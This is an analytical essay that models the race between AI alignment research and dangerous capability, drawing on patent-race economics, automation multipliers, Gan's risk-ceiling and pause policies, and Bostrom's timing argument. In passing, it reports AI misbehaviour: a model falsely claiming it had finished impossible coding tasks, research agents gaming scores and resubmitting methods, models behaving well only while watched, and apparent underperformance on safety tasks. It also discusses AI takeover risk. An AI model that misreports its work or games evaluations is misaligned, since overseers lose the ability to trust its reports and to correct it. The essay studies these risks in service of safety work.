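Expected future funding also affects when donors should spend. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman argued that donors should give sooner because Anthropic's employees might soon have billions to donate. He assumed the company was worth $300 billion, and it was reportedly considering a stock market listing at the time. If much of the employees' wealth goes to AI safety, diminishing returns will make an extra dollar less useful then than it is now, which strengthens the case for existing donors to spend early.

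Money given later also cannot make up for lost time. As *we need unhobbled donors* points out, new researchers take time to train, and organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and labs. Giving somewhat too early therefore does little harm compared with giving too late.

These models put no limit on how many good projects a funder can find. One reader of Cook and Corlouer's essay suspected that funders were already paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, and that much higher spending might do harm. If so, a funder could not reach the running example's 45 percent rate at first, and would urgently need to spend on finding people who can use the money.

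## Let alignment and capability research affect each other

Patent-race models usually let each firm's discovery date depend only on its own effort. If one firm in Reinganum's race doubles its research, its rivals may respond, but their work gets no easier or harder. The formula *a*/(*a* + *c*) likewise assumes that alignment and capability research don't affect each other, which is a poor description of AI. Some alignment methods make AI products better, and capable AI can do alignment research. The pace of capability research also affects how much alignment work gets done with each generation of AI.

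### Alignment work that speeds up capability

Suppose some extra alignment work adds an amount Δ to the alignment rate *a*. It also adds *β*Δ to the capability rate *c*, where *β* measures the spillover. The odds that alignment comes first change from *a*/*c* to (*a* + Δ)/(*c* + *β*Δ), so the work helps only if

(*a* + Δ)/(*c* + *β*Δ) > *a*/*c*.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *c*Δ > *aβ*Δ, or

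*β* < *c*/*a*.

In the running example, *c*/*a* is 2. Without spillover, raising the alignment rate by 10 percent adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance that alignment comes first. If *β* is 1, it adds about 1 point. If *β* is 2, it adds nothing, and if *β* is 3, it lowers the chance by about 1 point.

Oddly, the further behind alignment is, the more spillover its research can have and still improve the odds. The odds depend on percentage changes, and adding the same amount to both rates raises the smaller one by a larger percentage. If the expected times were reversed, with alignment 3 years away and capability 6, *β* would have to be below 0.5 for the odds to improve. Staged research and fixed work give the same condition when the deadline is memoryless, because their formulas also depend only on the ratio of *a* to *c*.

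A head start loosens the condition, since a faster capability rate does no harm until the head start ends. With a head start of *d* years, a small amount of extra alignment work helps if

*β* < (*c*/*a*)(1 + *d*(*a* + *c*)).

For a one-year head start in the running example, the limit rises from 2 to 3.

Nobody knows the value of *β*, but for some methods it is clearly above zero. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and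 competition into AI.

Later alignment work often has the same double use. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods in Anthropic's production training, they used data about which chat answers people find helpful, so a clear gain would also have improved a product. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten faults, including making unsupported claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. A company would want to fix these two even if it had no interest in long-term safety.

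### Does competition reward alignment?

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. Its main evidence comes from automated audits, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI showed less misaligned behaviour over 2025 even as they became more capable, though xAI's models did not follow this pattern.

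Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's published safety methods and compete for staff who care about responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence but accelerates the field. By the condition above, the strategy helps only if it speeds up alignment by a larger percentage than capability, and good safety practices at one company can't show whether it does.

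Competition rewards companies mainly for fixing faults that customers notice. A company will lose business if its model invents facts, but it may not if the model behaves well only while people are watching. Rinehart concedes that the encouraging trend may not continue in much more capable models, where such hidden faults would matter most.

### When AI takes over the research

Suppose alignment needs a fixed six years of work at human speed. After one year AI can take over the research, and dangerously capable AI arrives 18 months after that. Without AI's help, alignment would be three and a half years late.

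Five years of human-speed work remain when automation begins. If AI multiplies the speed of research by *m*, this takes 5/*m* years, so alignment is ready in time only if

5/*m* ≤ 1.5, or *m* ≥ 3.3.

At a multiplier of five, the remaining work takes one year and leaves six months to spare. An extra month of human work before automation would bring the finish only six days closer, because AI could do the same work in a fifth of the time.

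Even so, early work can decide the outcome. If the multiplier is three and alignment would finish two months late, six extra months of human work beforehand would close the gap. Early work also has value when the deadline is uncertain. If the wait from automation to the capability date is memoryless and averages 18 months, a multiplier of five gives alignment a 51.3 percent chance of coming first, and an extra month of early work adds about 0.6 percentage points. Saving a whole month adds only 0.4 points in the fixed-work version of the running example, because the deadline is less likely to fall close to alignment's finish date.

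The calculation assumes that AI speeds up every part of the research equally. If a share *s* of the remaining work stays at human speed and must happen in sequence with the rest, Amdahl's law gives a total of

5(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*) years.

At a multiplier of five, the work fits into 18 months only if *s*, the slow share, is at most 12.5 percent, or seven and a half months of work. If *s* is above 30 percent, alignment is late however fast the AI is. People should therefore begin with the slow parts, because a month of slow work done before automation brings the finish a month closer, compared with six days for a month of work that AI can speed up.

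*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) tries to identify those parts. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a planned experiment, within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected much slower progress on turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to be confident that a test detects it. AI might roughly double the speed of that work by suggesting definitions, but Africa expected no larger speedup within 18 months. Deciding which research directions matter would probably be automated last.

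Africa acknowledges that there is little quantitative evidence about the slower kinds of work, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. If a third of the remaining five years of work is framing precise questions, it takes ten months at twice human speed. The rest takes eight months at five times human speed. Together they take all 18 months.

### How much faster is research now?

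The best evidence on the speed of research concerns capability. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

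A doubling of progress requires much more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference:

1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better algorithms. To double the overall pace without extra computing power, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine.
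3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure.

If alignment research depends on experiments in the same way, a tenfold speed-up in labour would make it only about 3.2 times as fast, just short of the 3.3 needed in the example. A lab could speed it up further by giving alignment researchers a larger share of its computing power.

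For alignment itself, the evidence comes from individual experiments, and the results are impressive on tasks with a clear score. Wen and colleagues' agents closed most of a performance gap for about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea.

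The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents were also judged on the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to what a lab would need, since each generation of AI would have to help align the next. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was working directly to improve its score on this audit, so the result is weak evidence about other faults.

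There are also signs that progress may be slower on less tidy problems. In a separate mathematical task, Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A weakness confined to safety research would lower the multiplier for alignment but not for capability.

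Automated research can also improve capabilities. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, described the experiment by Wen and colleagues as the beginnings of an economy in which machines improve their own performance on more and more tasks. An agent that can raise a safety score by trial and error can often raise a capability score in the same way, so better tools for alignment research may have a high *β*.

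### What mathematics can teach about alignment

A rate of discovery can change suddenly, as it has in mathematics. Hisano and Sornette's study of the historical record suggested that an open conjecture had about a 1 percent chance of being solved each year. But in 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had been open for decades. Africa also reports that the best model's score on a benchmark of research-level problems that take people about a week rose from around 10 percent to 37.5 percent within a few months.

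A constant hazard rate can't represent such a jump, but we can easily let the rate change at a known date. Suppose both dates in the running example are memoryless and AI changes both rates after one year.

| Alignment rate after one year | Capability rate after one year | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as high | Unchanged | 56.4% |
| 5 times as high | 2 times as high | 46.8% |
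| 5 times as high | 5 times as high | 33.3% |
| 2 times as high | 5 times as high | 23.2% |

A large jump in alignment research therefore helps only if capability research doesn't jump by as much. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that this will happen, because a computer can check a formal proof. An AI system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that passes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this "crisp" and contrasts them with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also unreliable. Researchers can't safely release a superintelligent system to see whether it causes harm, so they have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge what the results imply. Capability researchers usually have an easier job because they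 can train a model and measure its performance directly.

Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but false evidence of safety even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In one test with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of cases that it had finished.

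Another problem is that tests can share flaws, which makes their combined results less reliable. Suppose each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous system. All three would pass it only 0.1 percent of the time if they fail independently, but could do so up to 10 percent of the time if they share a flaw. Evidence from AIs doing research is especially likely to share flaws, because copies of one model have the same training. According to Africa, Joseph Carlsmith is more hopeful that independent lines of evidence can make a case for safety reasonably easy to check. The disagreement is largely about how independent that evidence can be.

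Formal proofs would not remove the difficulty. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes the danger they care about.

In the models so far, alignment research either succeeds or is unfinished, and everyone can tell which. If one in five apparent solutions is wrong, the 51.3 percent chance in the automation example falls to 41 percent. The harm may be greater, because people who wrongly believe they have succeeded will stop looking and may release the system. A firm in a patent race would usually discover a similar mistake when its product failed to work.

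### What early human work is worth

The automation example adds human work to AI work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which human understanding determines how much useful research people can get from AI. People who know a field well can choose better questions and recognise bad answers, so early study makes all the later AI work more productive.

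If an extra month of human work before automation also raises the multiplier from, say, 5 to 5.25, the finish comes about 23 days closer instead of six.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence against the multiplicative model. Their agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas as in 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the faults and built the tests. Wen and colleagues think that designing such tests is becoming the main bottleneck, and human understanding seems most likely to multiply the value of AI there.

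One commenter on the essay thought early researchers should work on supervising AI, for instance by monitoring its reasoning, instead of studying the problems they eventually want it to solve. Better supervision would let people use more powerful models at the same risk, and would help with everyone's problems at once. Another participant replied that nobody can measure that risk without more fundamental research. Both kinds of work look more useful than running more routine experiments, which AI will soon be able to do quickly.

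### Less time at each level of capability

*Against racing to AGI* warns that racing leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. It also presents the opposing argument that slowing AI development may also slow alignment research, because alignment researchers need advanced AI both to study and to work with.

A single formula can represent both arguments. Write *x* for the level of capability, *m*(*x*) for the speed of alignment research with AI at that level, and *v*(*x*) for the speed at which capability rises through it. The alignment work completed before AI reaches the dangerous level *X* is

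*W* = ∫ *m*(*x*)/*v*(*x*) d*x*, from today's level to *X*.

Doubling *v* at every level halves *W*. Better AI and the deadline both arrive sooner, and researchers get half as much time with each generation of AI. This is true even if alignment research is impossible without advanced AI. In that case *m* is zero at low levels, so only the time spent at high levels counts, and that time is halved too.

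The table applies this to the automation example, where alignment needs six years of human-speed work and the multiplier after automation is five.

| Pace of capability research | Time before automation | Time from automation to capability date | Work completed, in years at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 months | 18 months | 8.5 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 6 months | 9 months | 4.25 |
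| Twice as fast before automation only | 6 months | 18 months | 8.0 |
| Twice as fast before automation, then slower, with the same capability date | 6 months | 24 months | 10.5 |

Racing throughout changes the outcome from success to failure. Racing only until automation loses half a year of human work and gains nothing. Racing helps only in the last row, where the capability date stays the same and researchers get six more months with AI that can do the work.

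So the case for getting better AI sooner depends on slowing down afterwards, or on a deadline that would stay the same either way. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that a lab or country in a race could slow down at the right moment, because competition makes it harder to hold back. It would also be strongly tempted to continue, since AI that can automate alignment research can probably automate much of capability research too.

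Speed would do no harm if researchers learned everything useful from a new system as soon as it appeared. Alignment progress would then depend only on the level of capability, not on the time spent at that level. This may be partly true of discoveries such as a new kind of misbehaviour, which researchers might notice on the first day. It is less plausible for experiments that run for weeks, or for checking the results of other experiments.

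Short delays can still allow a useful amount of alignment work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If every lab did the same and alignment research continued at five times human speed, six weeks would yield 30 weeks of human-speed work. Lifland, however, considers many years of slowdown necessary, even with AI's help on safety research.

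## Replace the finish line with gradually falling risk

A patent is granted on a specific date, but alignment research may have no end date, or none that anyone could recognise. A model can allow for this by tracking how much risk remains instead of whether alignment is solved.

One way to do this is to treat *safety knowledge* as a stock, *S*, which starts at zero and grows as researchers learn. If an AI system's hazard rate of catastrophe would be *h* without that knowledge, its hazard rate with the knowledge is

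*h* e^(−*S*).

Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to *S* halves the hazard. Ten halvings divide it by about a thousand, but no amount of knowledge brings it to zero. Under a fixed work requirement, completing nine-tenths of the work does nothing to reduce the risk. In this model, researchers who aim for ten halvings and manage nine leave the hazard at twice their target, but at about a five-hundredth of its starting level.

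### One formula with two meanings

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of two developers racing to deploy AGI, gives the chance that the system is aligned after safety research of length *t* as

1 − e^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the rate of learning. The memoryless discovery date has the same formula, and it can describe two different situations. In one, *λ* is the hazard rate of a discovery that removes all the danger. In the other, research steadily removes danger, so that a share e^(−*λt*) of the original risk is certain to be left at time *t*. Tan writes of diminishing returns to safety research, which suggests gradual progress, but also of a "perfectly aligned" system, which suggests a discovery.

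Suppose that *λ* is 1/6 a year, as in the running example, and that a system without any safety research would certainly cause a catastrophe. If alignment is a discovery, the formula gives a 63 percent chance that someone has made it after six years. A developer who can recognise the discovery should deploy the system if it has been made, and otherwise wait. If safety is a matter of degree, every system built that year carries a 37 percent risk, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. A developer who can't recognise the discovery also faces a 37 percent risk, and so has the same decision to make.

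The two models still differ in how much past research helps. If someone deploys the system as soon as it exists, the running example's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 33.3 percent in both. After a year without dangerously capable AI, that chance is still 33.3 percent if alignment depends on a discovery that no one has made yet. If safety improves gradually, the chance rises to 43.6 percent, because the year's research has permanently removed 15 percent of the risk.

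### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan builds a model around safety knowledge. The model covers a lab's takeoff period, during which the lab's AI capability, *F*, rises from 0 (AI fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task).

The lab's computing power, *K*, doubles every six months. A share *x* goes to capability research and a share *s* to safety research, and customers get the rest. Capability then rises at the rate

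d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) (*xK*)^*ε*.

Gan sets *ε* to one half, so quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed. The function *φ*, which represents AI's help with the research, grows tenfold over the takeoff period.

Safety knowledge grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *σy*(*s*).

Here *σ* is the knowledge gained in a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, and *y*(*s*) is the speed of research at a share *s*, relative to its speed at 5 percent. Returns diminish sharply, so giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

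Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate of catastrophe:

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) d*F*/d*t*] e^(−*S*).

The term *h*(*F*) is the *state hazard*, the danger per month of having a system with capability *F*. A deployed system can act against its developers' intentions at any time, so this danger accumulates for as long as the system exists. The term *k*(*F*) is the *step hazard*, the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where climbers face danger from each day spent high up and from each stretch they climb.

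If a lab takes twice as long over every step without learning anything, its total state hazard doubles and its total step hazard stays the same. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 regulatory proposal. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which strict limits on risk might cut to about 40 percent. It also assumes that there are three leading companies and that the United States could halt for about a year before China caught up. The AI Futures Project gives the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

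Nobody has measured *σ*, the number everything else depends on. Gan derives a value by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent, then working backwards. The result is 0.086 a month, so a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This figure is a forecast of what regulation could achieve, converted into a rate of learning, so it is not independent evidence that regulation would work.

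### Meeting a risk limit before a deadline

The AI Futures Project would ideally cap the existential risk each company may run, and gives the example of 1 percent a month. It admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Gan's version sets a *risk ceiling* of 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. It also sets a deadline, because a rival might overtake a lab that waits too long. Each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months.

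The minimum time needed to meet the ceiling follows in four steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate there is an even chance of catastrophe in about a week.
2. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so *S* must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. That is 5.8 halvings.
3. If safety research gets all the computing power, *S* grows by 0.236 a month, and each halving takes 2.9 months.
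4. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 allowed.

In general, the takeoff must last at least

ln(*h*₁/*C*) / (*σy*ₘₐₓ)

months, where *h*₁ is the final model's state hazard without protection, *C* is the ceiling and *y*ₘₐₓ is the fastest possible learning relative to the usual pace.

If safety research is less productive than Gan's fitted value, the work takes longer. At 57 percent of that value it takes the full 30 months, and below that no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Even the 57 percent figure is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the more capable models.

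A ceiling restores the finish line, because researchers must produce a set amount of knowledge by a set date. But the regulator chooses where the line is. Making the ceiling ten times stricter would raise the minimum time from 17 months to only 27, and research would have to reach about 90 percent of the fitted productivity.

The ceiling alone guarantees little safety. A lab whose hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. A policy that stays within the ceiling is much safer than this only if it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

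### Learn first, then replay

Under Gan's *learn-then-replay* policy, the lab stops capability research for the first 12 months and gives all its computing power to safety research. It then follows the full-speed path of development exactly one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research.

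This policy meets both limits if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. That is about a fifth more than the lower bound of 57 percent, mainly because the bound leaves out step hazard, which doubles the danger at the last stage and so requires one more halving. Between 57 and 69 percent, it remains open whether any policy would meet both limits.

At 69 percent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 percent figure is based on the higher, fitted productivity. With fitted productivity in both cases, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance.

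Customers get nothing until month 30, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years because the services become far more valuable in the later years. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling regardless, although a lab without customers would need another way to pay for its chips.

A regulator confident in the fitted productivity could choose a version that sacrifices less service. The lab would learn for only 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. This reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent but leaves a risk of about 8 percent, because the lab has a smaller safety margin.

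The policy also depends on early lessons still applying to later models. In Doraszelski's patent race, an organisation forgets over time, whereas in alignment research, knowledge may lose its value because the systems change. The table shows the required productivity, as a share of the fitted value, under different assumptions.

| Assumption about safety research | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
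|---|---|---|
| Productivity constant, all knowledge carries over | 57% | 69% |
| Productivity triples during the takeoff | 22% | 64% |
| Half the knowledge loses its value during the takeoff | 49% | 107% |

If half the knowledge is lost, learning first fails even at the fitted productivity.

The 8 percent figure also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because a top-expert system that is still under control can help align its successors. Suppose instead that the final model remains dangerous and the lab goes back to spending 5 percent of its computing power on safety. The state hazard then shrinks each month without ever reaching zero, and all of it from then on adds up to

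*h*₁e^(−*S*)/*σ*.

By this formula, the policy's total risk at 69 percent productivity is about 39 percent. Full speed is still far riskier, with catastrophe almost certain. But without a finish line, the risk depends heavily on what the lab does after the most capable system exists.

### When an extra month lowers the risk

Unlike in the simple race between two dates, delaying capability can hurt in Gan's model, because the world may spend the extra time alongside a dangerous system.

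Suppose the lab pauses for a short time and then continues as it would have done. Each month of the pause reduces the cumulative hazard by approximately

*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the present system. An extra month lowers the risk only if *mA* is larger than *w*.

At the start of Gan's takeoff, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002. With safety research at its usual pace, pausing for a month at that point removes 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002. By month 17, with one month to go at full speed, it removes about 0.06 and adds about 0.18, because the present system has become dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. An extra month of pause stops helping just before month 16, or at month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during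 the pause.

If nothing is learned from safety research, *m* is zero and a pause of this kind only prolongs exposure to the risk. A permanent slowdown has the same problem. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals, for example, would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, this stretches the takeoff to 30 months and, if safety research is useless, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

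Even a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power grows during the pause, so the lab afterwards spends less time at the levels where having a system is most dangerous. This result assumes that each step of progress is no more dangerous when progress is fast, which is doubtful. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

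A monthly ceiling can also backfire. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a lab that slows down just enough to obey Gan's ceiling finishes more than four years late. Its chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent, because it spends so long just below the limit.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this by comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety. If productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over, an immediate pause is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge loses its value, it is better to wait until about month 9, but this leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so having the pause matters much more than choosing the best start date.

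### When people die waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a different harm from waiting, which is that people die of ordinary causes before superintelligence can cure them. The analysis is *person-affecting*, meaning it considers only the interests of people who already exist.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase expected lifespans as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

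That figure is much less relevant if people can wait. Let the risk at launch start at *p*₀ and fall at a rate *r*, so that it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Expected lifespan is then longest if the launch happens after

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent.

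| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. With a starting risk of 75 percent, Gan's fitted rate of learning would give a best delay of about 3.4 years and a remaining risk of 2.3 percent.

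The results depend heavily on the ethical premise. Suppose we also care about future generations, so much that the only important drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 9 years to about 38. The remaining AI risk falls from 19 percent to just under 1 percent.

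Many replies attacked this premise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, wishes that are left out when only years of healthy life are counted. Another argued that the ethical framework determines the answer in advance, and that the paper should have made this much clearer.

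Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view was only one part of a more plausible ethics, but was worth studying separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if all possible future people count equally. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even modest concern for the future would lengthen the delays in the table.

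Other readers thought the model left out important outcomes. Superintelligence might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity research would justify a longer wait. The paper includes a version in which death rates fall early, but one reader objected that it treats this as a side case without estimating how likely it is.

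Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom denies that the analysis supports any particular policy, and he advises in the preface against fixating on the numbers. But Haggstrom's reading has some basis, since in many of the paper's scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default.

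In those scenarios the plan often includes a pause once AGI exists but before its full release. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. Progress might be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for another year, and then much slower. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years. Gan prefers learning early because of the opposite assumption, that early research is as productive as late research and its lessons last.

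Bostrom also considers what to do if nobody knows how risky the system is. Developers test it repeatedly while they make it safer, and the chance that it fails each test equals its current risk of catastrophe. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but can't easily confirm that a system is safe. A system with a 95 percent risk would almost never pass twice in a row. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20 percent risk eight times out of ten. Even five passes in a row would favour a 10 percent risk over a 20 percent risk by less than two to one.

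## Derive the deadline from competition between labs

The calculations so far have taken the capability rate *c* as given. But several labs are competing to build the most capable AI, and the capability date is the day the first of them builds a dangerous system. The strategic part of patent-race theory can therefore help explain how *c* depends on the number of labs, what they stand to win and how far apart they are in the race.

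### Adding up the labs

Suppose *N* labs work independently, each with a constant hazard rate. As with independent alignment teams, their hazard rates add up, and the total is *c*. Three labs with a rate of 1/9 a year would each take nine years on average, but their combined rate is the running example's 1/3 a year, so the first lab to reach the capability does so in three years on average.

A fourth lab of the same kind raises the combined rate to 4/9. The expected time to the capability falls from 3 years to 2 years and 3 months, and the chance that alignment comes first drops from 33.3 to 27.3 percent. If one of the original three labs left instead, the chance would rise to 42.9 percent.

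This calculation assumes that the other labs don't change their behavior when a rival enters. The founding models of patent races were built largely to work out whether they would.

### What a new rival does to each lab's effort

Suppose a lab can choose any hazard rate *x*, and that research at this rate costs *x*²/2 a year in suitable units. The winner receives a prize *P* and the losers nothing. The lab's rivals have a combined rate of *R*, and the interest rate is *r*. If the lab pays its costs year by year until somebody wins, the race is worth

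*V* = (*xP* − *x*²/2)/(*r* + *x* + *R*)

to it. The numerator is what the lab can expect to gain in a year, less what it spends. Dividing by *r* + *x* + *R* allows for interest and for the chance that the race ends. The best choice of *x* satisfies

*x* = *P* − *V*.

The left side is the marginal cost of effort. The right side is the gain from winning, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race. Doraszelski's model has the same first-order condition when past research has no effect on the hazard rate.

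A new rival makes the race worth less, so *V* falls and *x* rises. Lee and Wilde found this in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), and Reinganum found the same when firms can change their effort over time and patent protection is perfect.

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the paper that Lee and Wilde were reformulating, gives the opposite answer. In that model a firm pays for all its research at the start. If this costs *kx*²/2, where *k* is a constant, the lab chooses *x* to maximise

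*xP*/(*r* + *x* + *R*) − *kx*²/2,

and the best choice satisfies

*P*(*r* + *R*)/(*r* + *x* + *R*)² = *kx*.

Once *R* is at least as large as *x*, a further increase in *R* reduces the left side, so the lab does less research. An extra rival lowers the chance that the investment will pay off. This also happens in Lee and Wilde's model, but there the lab stops paying when the race ends, so an early end also saves it money.

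The table applies both models to the running example, with interest at 5 percent and with prizes and costs that give three labs a combined rate of 1/3 a year.

| Number of labs | Each lab's effort unchanged | Costs paid at the start | Costs paid during the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 40.9% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

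AI labs pay in both ways, committing money to data centres years ahead and paying salaries and electricity bills as they go. The choice makes little difference here. More labs bring the capability date closer in every column, and the labs' reactions change alignment's chance by only a few percentage points.

### Why competing labs go faster than they would together

Suppose the three labs paid their costs during the race but chose their rates together to maximize their joint profit. Their combined rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.16 a year. The expected capability date would move from 3 years away to 6.4, and the chance that alignment comes first would rise from 33.3 to 51.6 percent.

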